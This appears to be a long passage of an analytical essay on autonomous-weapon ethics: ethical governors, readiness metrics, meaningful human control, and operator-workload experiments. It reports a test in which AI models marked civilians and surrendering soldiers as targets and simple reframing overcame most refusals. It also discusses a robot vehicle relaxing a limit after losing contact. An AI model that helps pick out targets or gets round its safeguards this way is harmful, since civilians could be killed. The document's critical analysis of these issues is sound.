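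Akay and colleagues conclude that human judgement is important. But the expert never said how much proportionality matters. The expert's prior is a guess about how variance divides between the scenarios, and proportionality gained weight because that guess was worse for proportionality. If the expert had guessed its shares exactly, the divergence would be zero, proportionality would have no weight, and force protection would decide everything.

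The other two versions also have problems. Akay and colleagues' formula gives an attribute more weight when its variance is similar for every option, because entropy is highest in that case, although they say such an attribute should count for less. With only two attributes, the version that produced 0.50 and 0.50 gives equal weights whatever the data, if it gives any at all. Scenario 1 ranks first whenever force protection has a weight above about 0.46, so the ranking depends on which formula the engineer picked. Akay and colleagues suggest that an autonomous weapon could use the same approach to derive its own weights and decide whether to fire, but nothing in this example supports that.

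### A governor with a learned risk estimate

Arkin told Robohub, a robotics website, that his group had also developed a governor for health care, and some of the newer work is on civilian robots. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a governor for robot arms that handle objects near people. It is "neuro-symbolic" because it combines a trained neural network with explicit rules.

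The network is a small language model, which they trained on written examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. It reads a description of the task and estimates the probability that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score from the model's two probabilities, for "safe" and "unsafe":

$$R = 0.6\,p_{\text{unsafe}} + 0.2\,(1 - \max p) + 0.2\,\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

If $R$ reaches a set threshold, the arm moves to a safe pose instead of doing the task. The middle term rises with the model's uncertainty and the last term rises with its confidence, so they partly cancel out. The design is also supposed to verify obligations, but the threshold is the only rule in the published algorithm.

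In the test, the model classified about 73% of descriptions correctly. It passed 419 of the 1,285 unsafe ones, about a third, as acceptable. It had also overfitted, or learned its training examples too closely. Its error on those examples fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05, while its error on new ones rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75. The governor let through too many unsafe tasks to be the conservative safety filter that Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut call it.

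The governor also scores only the description of an action, so "Hand the cup to the visitor" gets the same score whether the water in the cup is cold or boiling. A robot arm usually has a safe pose to return to, but a gun guarding a crewed vehicle may have no safe default, because holding fire can also get people killed.

### Measuring ethical readiness

A commander choosing between such systems needs to know how each performs on a particular kind of mission. DARPA (2024), the Pentagon's research agency, hired seven contractors to work out how to measure this in a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). The programme, which builds no weapons, aims to quantify how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready an autonomous system is for it. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said at the start that nobody knew whether this was possible. In *COVAR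 to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller describes a two-phase, 24-month programme and compares its goal to the "technology readiness levels" that engineers have used since the 1970s.

One contract went jointly to Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales, where Akay and colleagues work, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). Another, worth $3.9 million, went to the software company Kitware. Its staff helped produce the programme's most informative results so far, in May 2026.

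In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) broke down the Pentagon's five AI principles (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into 135 things that a simulator can record, such as whether a drone detects a certain vehicle. They then tested a simulated quadcopter that had to find and report military equipment, such as a mobile radar. Across 215 configurations, they varied the drone's direction of approach, how well the objects were hidden, and how many civilians were nearby and how close they were.

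The drone was good at telling civilians from enemy personnel, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets that had bystanders next to them, even in the easy configurations. The fault was in its software rather than its cameras, because the drone had recognised the bystanders but did not take enough account of them when it marked a target. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

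The scoring system is less convincing, because failing a test can raise a drone's score. A drone that passes a test earns the test's difficulty as its score, and its score for a group of tests is the lowest among those it passed. In one worked example, a system passes tests with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80 and scores 30. In another run, it fails the easiest test and its score rises to 50. A separate "confidence" figure, the pass rate, falls from 100% to about 66%.

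Arkin has worked on a different scale with Lockheed Martin, also an ASIMOV contractor. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose a number for legal compliance and optional letters for ethics. A 0 means the proposed use is illegal, a 1 means it meets the legal minimum, and higher numbers mean it exceeds that minimum. An A means the system deliberately reduces civilian harm more than the law requires, and a D means it can help a soldier with difficult choices. They illustrate the process with the 2009 convoy, hospital and taxi. Rating law and ethics separately seems sensible, since a high mark for one should not hide a failure in the other. The paper describes an unfinished scheme and reports no test results.

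### A wrong label on the patrol

Suppose the armed robot on the patrol has a governor like Arkin's. Its rules of engagement require it to fire at any armed person who keeps approaching after a warning. The person in the side street is a civilian carrying firewood who has not understood the loudspeaker warning. The camera software labels the bundle as a rifle and the person as a combatant with a certainty of 0.93, which is above the threshold of 0.90.

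| Step | The governor's result | The actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | An armed combatant who has ignored a warning | A civilian with firewood who did not understand it |
| Prohibitions | None applies, since there is no hospital, landmark or surrender | The law forbids attacking this person |
| Obligations | Fire, because an armed person is still approaching | The order does not cover this person |
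| Collateral damage | Zero, because there are no civilians nearby | A civilian will probably die |
| Output | Fire | The robot should hold fire |

Every step after the first works as its designers intended. The label also determines whose death counts as collateral damage, so if the only person in danger is a mislabelled civilian, the governor reports no expected civilian harm, and the attack would appear lawful in the log.

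Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption of the design. The certainty threshold helps if the software assigns lower certainty to wrong labels. At a certainty of 0.85, the governor would have blocked the shot, and the robot could have moved to get a better view. But image classifiers can assign high certainty to a wrong label, and checking that label against more rules doesn't help. A second robot's camera across the street might help, because it could show the firewood.

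Arkin and colleagues wrote that if designers left out the override that permits firing, the system could "only err on the side of not firing". The firewood case is a counterexample, since nobody has overridden anything. A missing fact can cause the same kind of error. If a clinic isn't on the robot's map, the formula "target near a medical facility" evaluates to false, and the governor treats the area as clear.

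### Can the law of war be coded?

Some rules can clearly be programmed into robots. A mission boundary is a line on a map, and a ban on bombing a known hospital is easy to write as a formula. Keeping the rules up to date is also manageable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) proposes an architecture that would check an AI agent's acts against machine-readable clauses, including the law in force at that moment, and would tie each agent to a legally responsible person. The dispute is mostly about rules that require judgement.

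Proportionality is the hardest of these rules to program. Critics object that no number can express how much civilian harm a military advantage justifies, because the advantage depends on the rest of the campaign, and harm and advantage have no common unit. Arkin's table avoids the calculation by having people fill in the answers beforehand. Commanders have to make this comparison anyway, and writing the limits down lets lawyers inspect them before anyone is under fire, which is a good argument for using a number as a ceiling. But an attack below the ceiling isn't necessarily proportionate, because the person who filled in the table did not know the circumstances of that attack. The top row also has no ceiling, because it accepts high collateral damage for a target of level 5.

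Akay and colleagues assume that acceptable measures for the moral attributes already exist, and they leave indicators for proportionality to future work. They also count military advantage twice in their example, once as force protection and once as part of proportionality.

Rules can also conflict. When an order to attack conflicts with a prohibition, Arkin's governor checks the prohibitions first, so the robot holds fire. This is the right default for most cases, but it treats doing nothing as always permissible, which it isn't in a moral dilemma. In the case of the Taliban fighters on the apartment roof, the governor could block an air strike, but it has no rule about the soldiers this would leave under fire. Arkin and colleagues reply that a robot needs no right of self-defence and can value civilian lives above its own survival. That removes the dilemma when only the robot is in danger,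 but not on the patrol, where the robot is guarding a crew.

Designers can also look for conflicts in advance. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Google researchers used a language model to write rules for robots, invent situations in which a rule would give a bad answer, and amend the rule to cover each case. (Their test set is also called ASIMOV, but it is unrelated to DARPA's programme.) This method finds gaps faster than people would, but it can't settle what the rule ought to be when both answers wrong someone.

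A third objection is that robots cannot read context. A man with his hands up may be surrendering or signalling to others, and a soldier uses the whole scene to tell which. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) found that leading AI models, when shown mostly computer-generated drone images, often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets. Vals AI did not measure accuracy in a real weapon system, so this is not an error rate, but it casts doubt on the idea that better general-purpose models have already solved the problem. Arkin expects robots to become better than soldiers at reading context eventually, though he has never claimed they can do it today. The case for a governor depends heavily on whether he is right, because its rules only work with correct labels.

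The best argument for coded rules is that a robot following them wouldn't act from fear or revenge, as the soldiers it replaces might. One of Arkin's test cases comes from video of an American helicopter attack on three insurgents who were planting a bomb. The crew killed two and wounded the third, and then received an instruction to kill the wounded man. Arkin's governor treats a wounded or surrendering enemy as a non-combatant, and the robot tells friendly forces to take a prisoner. If the sensors recognise the wound, the robot will follow that rule even if the man has killed friends of its operators.

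This advantage is smaller than it looks because people set the thresholds and necessity levels, and they may do so after a week of heavy losses. A frightened soldier may fire on one person, but if a frightened staff officer lowers a threshold, the change applies to every robot that receives the update. Soldiers also sometimes hold fire out of pity, and the governor has no equivalent once an obligation applies.

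Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, thinks this debate starts from the wrong question. She asks whether current choices are likely to lead to a more violent future, rather than what would make weapons comply with the law. Even a perfect governor would not settle her question. If robots make attacks cheaper and safer for the attacker, there may be more attacks, and more civilians may die even though each attack is lawful.

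### When a robot refuses an order

Arkin and colleagues ask whether a lethal autonomous system may refuse an unethical order, and answer "an unequivocal yes". They point out that soldiers have to obey only lawful orders, and they want the robot to explain its refusal.

Arkin's robot drops its refusal if two authorised people enter their codes, whereas a soldier who believes that an order is a war crime should still refuse when a second officer repeats it. After the override, Arkin and his colleagues treat the robot as an extension of the soldiers, who take full responsibility. The robot's initial refusal slows an unlawful attack and leaves a record of it. That may be enough to stop a soldier acting in anger, but it won't stop two people who have agreed to break the law.

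On the patrol, suppose the operator orders the robot to fire at the approaching person before anyone has given the warning that the rules of engagement require. The governor blocks the shot. This saves a life if the person is a civilian, but if the person is carrying a bomb and is ten metres away, the crew may die while the operator tries to reach a superior for the second code. A designer can't make the robot refuse only bad orders, because it would have to identify them and may have the same wrong label for the person as everyone else. The designer therefore has to choose which mistake to make harder. For lethal force, it seems right to make firing harder than holding fire, but the robot should never be able to refuse an order to stop.

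Robots that run on commercial language models can also refuse tasks because of the developer's training rather than the commander's rules of engagement. According to Vals AI, current models typically refuse to make a strike decision directly but seldom refuse to pick out targets in an image, and simple changes in how the tester framed the task overcame most refusals. Refusing to make the strike decision does little to protect civilians if the model has already marked them as targets and another program carries out the attack.

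## Which moral decisions the human keeps

Someone still has to settle which decisions should never go to a machine, even if a governor can block a shot and a language model can refuse an order. Participants in the debate on autonomous weapons usually answer that humans must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and so remain morally responsible for it. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a November statement, the International Committee of the Red Cross warned states to act now to preserve this control. A UN arms conference ended the same month without a mandate for a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

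### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most influential philosophical account. It argues that having a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful control, because that person may simply press a button when a light comes on, or may misjudge what the machine can do. The argument starts from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia stops them from going outside to help a person in the street fails the first test, and someone who acts because they were brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and its software as part of the process that leads to a soldier's action, and they derive a condition for the whole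 system from each test.

**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it. It has to correctly detect the facts that matter, such as whether children are near a target, and change its behaviour when those facts give its users a reason to act differently. The simulated quadcopter that Diller and colleagues tested recognised bystanders but still marked the targets next to them, so it met only the first requirement.

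Tracking also depends on what the system would do in other circumstances, so a good test record does not prove it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. A drone that learned to recognise military trucks by the mud around them would pass every trial on a muddy range.

**Tracing** means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody then meets both requirements, so there is a responsibility gap.

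The person's understanding can come well before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject the view that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. But they also doubt that following NATO's targeting procedures would be enough. They cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who says that before deploying an autonomous drone, a general would have to consider, among other things, whether the enemy could take over its software and whether the staff could switch it off immediately.

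An attack can be under meaningful human control and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, because the weapon tracks the commander's bad reasons and the attack traces back to someone who understood it. The account also leaves open the hardest question, which is whose reasons are "relevant". On the patrol, the planning agent could track the commander's wish for speed perfectly while ignoring all the residents' reasons for keeping robots off their street.

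A different problem arises when the reasons don't settle what to do. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) gives the example of an officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages. The officer could negotiate or punish them, and there may be no fact about which is better. The options aren't equally good either, because slightly improving one would not make it the better choice. Software that scores both options will nearly always score one higher, but the difference may reflect only the scoring method. The officer could then explain what was good about the recommended option but not why it was better than the other, which weakens tracing as well.

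Kozlovski suggests that software should detect such cases and flag them to a human. This seems right for the apartment building with Taliban fighters on its roof, where a single score for an air strike would hide the conflict. But he also notes that such cases may be common, and a system that made no recommendation in any of them might not be very useful.

### An informed choice made in time

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) cites a more practical requirement from a NATO research group. People must be able to make informed choices early enough to influence what the system does. To be informed, they must understand the situation and the machine well enough to predict what the machine will do.

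If the software gives an operator ten seconds to veto a shot, but the operator needs six to find the right camera and five more to work out what it shows, the veto expires before the operator knows whether to use it. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that a person in this position becomes the scapegoat for a badly designed system, which they call a "moral crumple zone", using the researcher Elish's term.

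Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise as it happens. Prior control gives people time to think, but they have to guess what the situation will be. In real time they can know the situation, but they may have only seconds to decide. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late changes.

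### Five ways to divide the decisions

Both groups of researchers work at TNO, a Dutch research institute that describes such arrangements as team design patterns. These are reusable descriptions of who does, decides and explains what in a human-machine team. Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate several of them with a surveillance drone. Flying low makes the search more thorough but invades the privacy of any civilians below.

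Under the **advice** pattern, the drone's software sets out the options and a person chooses the height. Under **takeover**, the drone flies by itself until the person watching notices civilians and decides whether it should climb. Under **flagging**, the drone detects the civilians and prompts a person to decide. Under **prior decisions**, a person forbids low flight over civilians before the mission, and the drone follows that rule. Under **supplied values**, the drone uses a model of human values to work out the right height itself.

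| Pattern | Who spots the moral issue | Who decides | Who can take the decision back | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The human | The human | The human, until someone acts on it | The human drifts towards the advice, or events move too fast |
| Takeover | The human | The machine, then the human after taking over | The human | The human isn't watching, or takes over without knowing the situation |
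| Flagging | The machine | The human for flagged cases, the machine for the rest | The human, who can reassign any case | The machine treats a moral decision as routine |
| Prior decisions | The human, while planning | The human | Nobody during the mission, unless the team adds a final human check | Something happens that the planner did not foresee |
| Supplied values | The machine | The machine | Nobody during the mission, though the human can correct the values afterwards | The model of human values is wrong |

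When the operator has to decide when to take over from the drone, a distracted operator can miss civilians but might notice them a moment later. When the drone has to flag moral decisions to the operator, it will never flag a risk to civilians it doesn't recognise.

Giving the drone its values is in tension with van Diggelen and colleagues' own rule that humans must make all the moral decisions. They suggest that people might still indirectly control the drone's decisions if all its values came from people, and that this may be the only feasible kind of control over very capable machines in complex settings. But a person who supplies values hasn't decided any particular case, and may be surprised by what those values imply.

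Restricting where a machine may act alone can avoid part of the problem. The Goalkeeper, a naval gun that shoots down missiles, can fire autonomously. Van Diggelen and colleagues report that crews use this mode only against fast incoming missiles in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. A patrol in a town has no comparable area, because civilians may be on any street.

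### The triage experiment

Van der Waa and colleagues tested advice, flagging and supplied values in a simulated hospital during a pandemic. Seven health professionals took part in the Netherlands in November 2020. Four had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in a hospital. The participants had to send each patient to intensive care, to a general ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited.

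Each participant first sorted 16 patients alone, then worked with an advising agent, a flagging agent and an autonomous agent, in that order. One person missed the flagging round because of a technical fault. The researchers asked participants to think aloud and interviewed them about each round.

The advising agent recommended whatever care ten non-experts had most often chosen for that patient, if a bed was free. The other two agents scored each patient, starting with 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild. They then added or subtracted 0.25 for each priority the participant had stated when asked about age, profession, gender and family situation. A score of 2.5 or more meant intensive care, and a score from 1.5 up to 2.5 meant the ward.

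These small adjustments could outweigh the symptoms. Suppose a participant gave priority to people under 60, medical staff and parents. A 45-year-old nurse with children and average symptoms would score 2.75 and go to intensive care. A 70-year-old retired teacher with no children and severe symptoms would score 2.25 and go to the ward. The participant may have meant these priorities only as tie-breakers between equally sick patients.

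The flagging agent also used a narrow definition of a moral decision. It passed patients to the human when two had the same score and only one bed was left. If they scored 3.25 and 2.75, both high enough for intensive care, it did not classify the choice as moral. In Kozlovski's terms, the agent could detect a tie but not a case in which the reasons fail to settle the choice.

Most participants seem to have liked the advising agent best, though the paper variously gives the number as three, five and all seven. Participants also felt most in control with this agent, yet many readily changed their decision when its advice differed from their own view. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best", although the advice had not come from doctors.

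With the flagging agent, the work went faster and everyone valued being able to reassign patients. But most found it hard to keep an overview, because the agent might fill a bed they needed for one of their own patients. They ended up trying to watch the agent's patients too. Average agreement with the statement "I felt responsible for the well-being of patients" fell slightly, from about 4.6 out of 5 with the advising agent to 4.2.

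All the participants were uncomfortable with the autonomous agent, which they couldn't overrule. They did not feel responsible for its decisions, and none felt that answering the questions about priorities gave them control, even when they thought the agent had followed their answers. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people feel less control and responsibility when the effects of their choices come late. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the delay from that of the lack of a veto, because the autonomous design had both.

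The agents offered three kinds of explanation:

- A **confidence** explanation reports how sure the agent is, for example by giving how often it was right in similar cases.
- A **feature attribution** lists the facts that influenced the decision, such as a patient's age.
- A **contrastive** explanation gives the reason for one option over another, such as the ward over intensive care.

Participants rarely used the explanations because they felt too rushed, although they later rated them as useful. One said of the autonomous agent, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". Several wanted pictures instead of text. Van der Waa and colleagues also propose showing people the consequences of their values as they set them, perhaps by simulation. That seems more promising, because a participant who saw the nurse and the teacher in advance could correct the priorities while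 there was still time to think.

This exploratory study had seven participants, too few to establish that one design is better than another. Because the order was fixed, practice or tiredness could explain some of the differences. The researchers mainly measured how much control people felt they had and did not compare how good the decisions were. Triage also differs from combat because no enemy tries to deceive the team.

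In a study by van Diggelen and colleagues, eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual search-and-rescue mission with unarmed, dog-shaped robots. The soldiers felt less in control when they didn't know what an out-of-sight robot was doing, so the researchers decided the next design should help soldiers keep track of the robot's location and activities. Some soldiers also said human control was important but should not add to their workload by requiring them to approve many of the robot's actions. To limit that burden, van Diggelen and colleagues suggest investing in prior control, the kind that gave the triage participants no feeling of control.

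Operators can have control without feeling it, since a well-chosen limit works whether or not they feel its effect. The feeling still matters, because responsibility for the machine's actions can only be traced to someone who accepts it. The evidence is limited, but people who only set the values beforehand may not accept that responsibility.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues think the military should replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command" as its standard. They define meaningful control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, which is stricter than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account. Such oversight needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and it reduces the machine's speed considerably. Armies also already assign responsibility through command.

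Their proposal extends mission command to machines. Like a human subordinate, a machine would choose its own method within the purpose and limits that a commander sets. They trace the term "advance control directives" to a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed these directives to spell out what an autonomous system may do in a range of situations. Devitt modelled them on the documents in which patients state in advance what medical care they would accept.

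Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with a fictional battle in which an unmanned vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander picks a partly hidden route and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without waiting. The commander receives the news partway through and approves.

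The detour was sensible, but the example shows a weakness in the proposal. The vehicle relaxed a limit because it had lost contact, and an enemy with a jammer can cause that at any time. The vehicle can reasonably relax a limit on journey time in such a case, but it shouldn't relax a ban on driving through an occupied village. The commander would therefore have to say in advance which limits still hold without contact, and as usual with prior control, nobody can foresee every case.

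The main objection is that a human subordinate understands the commander's intent and can be punished for ignoring it. A lieutenant with the same orders would know without being told that speed matters less if the patient has died, and that concealment doesn't justify driving over an injured civilian on the track. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a machine needs only a working model of the mission and its limits, and that the commander needs only confidence in the machine, since mutual trust is impossible. They also change Bunker's earlier answers on principles such as shared understanding and initiative from "yes and no" to "yes", but they base this largely on a fictional scenario whose outcome they chose.

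Confidence should rest on evidence, but Hepworth and colleagues concede that researchers have measured shared understanding only on the human side. A machine's understanding, they write, is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". Soldiers can also see understanding where there is none. They imagine a supply vehicle that stays close to the platoon sergeant. It seems loyal, but a quirk in its reward function causes the behaviour.

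In the paper's story, the vehicle repeats its orders back to the commander, which confirms that it received them but doesn't show how it will interpret them. A better check would be to give it difficult cases before the mission, such as an injured civilian on the track and a dead radio, and see which limits it breaks. Human subordinates misunderstand orders too, but a commander has known people all their life and can guess how a lieutenant is likely to go wrong.

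The point about punishment can be partly answered. One purpose of punishment is to give subordinates a reason to respect limits when nobody is watching. Engineers can build some limits into a machine instead, and the army can withdraw a model that breaks them. For a simple boundary on a map, this may work better than threatening a frightened lieutenant with punishment.

Punishment also makes the person who did wrong answer for it, and a machine can't answer for what it does. A lieutenant who exceeds an order takes at least part of the blame, but if a machine exceeds an order, the blame falls on other people or on nobody. Hepworth and colleagues say that a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment, so a chain of responsibility always exists. This doesn't follow, because everyone in the chain may have decided without understanding what the machine would do. Meaningful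 human command therefore has to meet the tracing condition, just as meaningful human control does.

On the patrol, a commander could reasonably delegate the detour around a blocked street in this way, with a firm limit on which streets the robots may use. An order to "protect the crew" is much harder to delegate to the armed robot. If the person in the side street kept walking, the robot would have to decide what the order required, and it could not be held responsible for a wrong decision.

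## Supervising several robots while watching for attack

All of these arrangements need someone to notice problems in time to act. On the patrol, that person supervises four robots while watching a street. Between 2010 and 2017, US Army researchers published a series of experiments on similar jobs. Their planning agent usually made the work easier, but operators still missed many of the armed people they were supposed to find.

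### The fan-out estimate

The fan-out is the number of robots that one operator can keep working. As Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, explains, a robot can work alone for a while before its performance drops, and the operator can use that time to attend to other robots. If the neglect time is how long a robot can be left alone and the interaction time is how long each contact with it takes, then

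$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1.$$

If each robot can work alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to five others while one works, and so supervise six in all. But if each contact takes 40 seconds because the operator has to make a moral judgement, such as whether a person in the video is a threat, the fan-out falls to $50/40 + 1 = 2.25$, or two robots in practice. A better planner lengthens the neglect time but doesn't shorten the judgement, so even doubling the neglect time to 100 seconds would raise the fan-out only to 3.5.

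Under the formula, one guard could oversee 255 machines, as in the security system that Carroll, Gilbreath and colleagues described, only if each machine ran for about 42 minutes between ten-second contacts. That may be realistic for a fence sensor, but not for a robot in a hostile street. Sandia National Laboratories' *One-Control Many* describes a system in which one operator directs three to six vehicles. Chen and colleagues cite a review of search experiments in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at anywhere from four robots to nine or more, depending on their autonomy and surroundings.

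Sycara calls the fan-out an upper bound, partly because it leaves no time for anything else. With six robots, the operator in the example is busy for all 60 seconds of every minute. If they spend 20 of those seconds watching the street, they can supervise only four robots. If each judgement takes 40 seconds and they still spend a third of their time watching the street, they can supervise only one.

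The formula also assumes that robots ask for help one after another at regular intervals. A standard queueing model instead lets both times vary randomly around their averages. With six robots and ten-second contacts, a robot then waits an average of about 14 seconds for the operator. With the patrol's four robots and 40-second judgements, the average wait is about 75 seconds, long enough for a person to walk about 100 metres.

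Even this model underestimates the demands on the operator, because it treats the robots' requests as independent. In an ambush, several robots would probably raise an alarm at the same moment. If all four did, and each alarm needed a 40-second judgement, the last would wait two minutes for the operator's attention.

### Adding robots and adding an agent

Chen and colleagues' first RoboLeader experiment, in 2010, tested 30 people from the Orlando area. Each person completed one mission with four ground robots and another with eight. They had to find ten armed insurgents and ten roadside bombs in the robots' video. They also had to reroute a robot six times per mission, for example because a street was blocked. Some participants had the planning agent, which proposed the new routes, and the others worked without it.

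Doubling the number of robots from four to eight made people worse at finding threats. The share they found fell from 75% to 61% without the agent and from 77% to 63% with it. They were also less aware of how the mission was going. The share of questions they answered correctly, on matters such as which areas the robots had searched, fell from nearly half to about a quarter.

The agent shortened missions by 13%, from about 24 minutes to 21, but did not significantly improve threat detection. People with the agent also enlarged the robots' video less often, which Chen and colleagues interpret as complacency, or checking less because they rely on the machine. This is weak evidence of complacency because shorter missions gave people less time to enlarge the video, and how often they did so did not predict how many threats they found.

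Chen and colleagues then gave 28 people a harder task. Participants had to surround a slow-moving truck with four ground robots while searching the robots' video for armed insurgents. An aerial drone tracked the truck, so the map always showed the truck's position. People who planned the routes by hand trapped the truck 63% of the time, compared with 89% across the three versions in which the agent helped.

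The most automated version was not the most successful by this measure. In two versions, people chose each robot's destination and the agent worked out how to get there. They trapped the truck 96% of the time with the plainer of the two, and 86% of the time with the one that also displayed bars rating how well the robots were closing in. When the agent chose the destinations too, the figure was again 86%. (The fully automated version did get the best average score for blocking the truck's escape routes.)

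People found between 61% and 64% of the insurgents whether or not the agent was helping, although they reported a lower workload with its help. This undercuts a common argument for such agents, that automating the robots frees the soldier to watch for attackers. It may do so, but success with the robots doesn't show how well the soldier is watching, so someone has to measure that separately.

### False alarms and misses

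The agent in those two experiments gave reliable advice. The Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013) reprints an experiment in which Chen and Barnes made the agent unreliable. Forty participants each managed four robots and looked for ten insurgents among about 600 civilians. One of their two missions also included about 600 friendly soldiers who, like the insurgents, carried weapons. Participants also had to watch four gauges and answer a recorded question every 30 seconds.

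For half the participants, the agent raised false alarms by proposing detours when nothing had happened. For the other half, it missed real events, which participants had to notice on the map themselves. The false-alarm group found 72% to 96% of the insurgents, depending on the crowd and the agent's reliability, while the other group found 52% to 73%.

The agent's misses made people worse at finding insurgents, even though the agent had no part in that task. People who could not rely on it to report events apparently kept looking at the map, and they did know more about the overall situation, but they had less attention left for the video. On the patrol, a planner that sometimes fails to report a blocked street could therefore make the operator less likely to see someone approaching the vehicle.

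This experiment does not show that designers should always prefer false alarms. People could check an alarm at a glance because every real event had an icon on the map, whereas the patrol's operator has no icon to show whether a person with a bundle is dangerous. The missions with misses also had ten real events instead of five, which meant more work. Chen and Barnes doubt that this explains the result, because people who had to correct eight routes themselves did not find significantly fewer insurgents than people who had to correct two. Earlier research they cite found that operators respond less to alerts after many false ones.

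In this experiment, Chen and Barnes called one version of the agent 60% reliable, although it missed eight of the ten events. The figure makes sense only if it also counts the times when nothing happened and the agent correctly proposed nothing. An army buying an alerting system should ask how many real events it misses, because a system that never raises an alarm would be right nearly all the time on a quiet street.

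### Threats close to the operator's own vehicle

In the experiments described so far, people searched distant streets through the robots' cameras. In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013), participants had a vehicle of their own to protect. Thirty people each commanded a convoy of their own crewed vehicle, a ground robot ahead of it and a drone. They had to keep the three at set distances from each other, change the route when a report or obstacle required it, and watch video from all around their vehicle for armed civilians.

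Everyone completed three missions: one without the agent, one in which it kept the vehicles at the right distances, and one in which it also proposed routes. Wright and colleagues tracked where people looked. The times in the table are shares of total mission time, and the figures for the views ahead and behind each combine three sections of the screen.

| | No agent | Agent keeps the distances | Agent also proposes routes |
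|---|---|---|---|
| Threats found | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| Time on the map | 37.4% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Time on the view ahead of the vehicle | 34.0% | 47.9% | 47.5% |
| Time on the view behind it | 19.6% | 20.4% | 21.3% |
| Workload score (higher is harder) | 69 | 55 | 47 |

Without the agent, people spent more than a third of the mission looking at the map and missed nearly half the threats near their route. With the agent, they spent roughly half as much time on the map and found more threats. Threat detection had not improved in the pursuit experiment. The difference may be that here the agent took over a whole task, pausing and restarting vehicles to keep them apart.

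People spent most of the time they saved on the map watching the view ahead, and hardly any of it watching the view behind. With the agent's help, they still missed about a third of the threats. An attacker would have good reason to come from behind, so the remedy may have to be a robot or a second soldier covering the rear rather than a better route planner.

Letting the agent propose routes as well reduced the workload further but did not improve detection on average. The effect depended on spatial ability, which Wright and colleagues had measured as the ability to imagine facing in another direction. People with low scores found more threats with each increase in automation. People with high scores did best when the agent only kept the distances, and dropped to the level of the low scorers when it also proposed routes. Wright and colleagues suggest that skilled operators disengaged when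 they had too little to do. Each group had only 15 people, so this hypothesis should be tested before it is used to set the level of automation.

Operators' abilities mattered in other experiments too. People with higher spatial ability found more threats in the 2010 experiment and in the one with false alarms and misses. When the agent missed events, people who rated themselves as good at directing their attention did better across the tasks. Frequent video-game players often had a better picture of the mission. The researchers suggest selecting and training operators accordingly, which seems reasonable, but a unit under fire has to use whoever is available. An army that has measured these differences can't fairly treat a missed threat as mere carelessness. It should decide how many robots to give an operator by testing the weaker operators it intends to use.

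The experiments probably overstate some of the difficulty, because the participants were paid volunteers with about an hour's training. Soldiers who had practised for months might do much better. In another respect, the task was too easy. To report a threat, participants only had to click on any armed person who was not a friendly soldier. They did not have to decide whether the person was a shopkeeper guarding a store or a police officer out of uniform, and a wrong click hurt nobody. None of the detection figures includes the 40-second judgement.

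### Explanations from the agent

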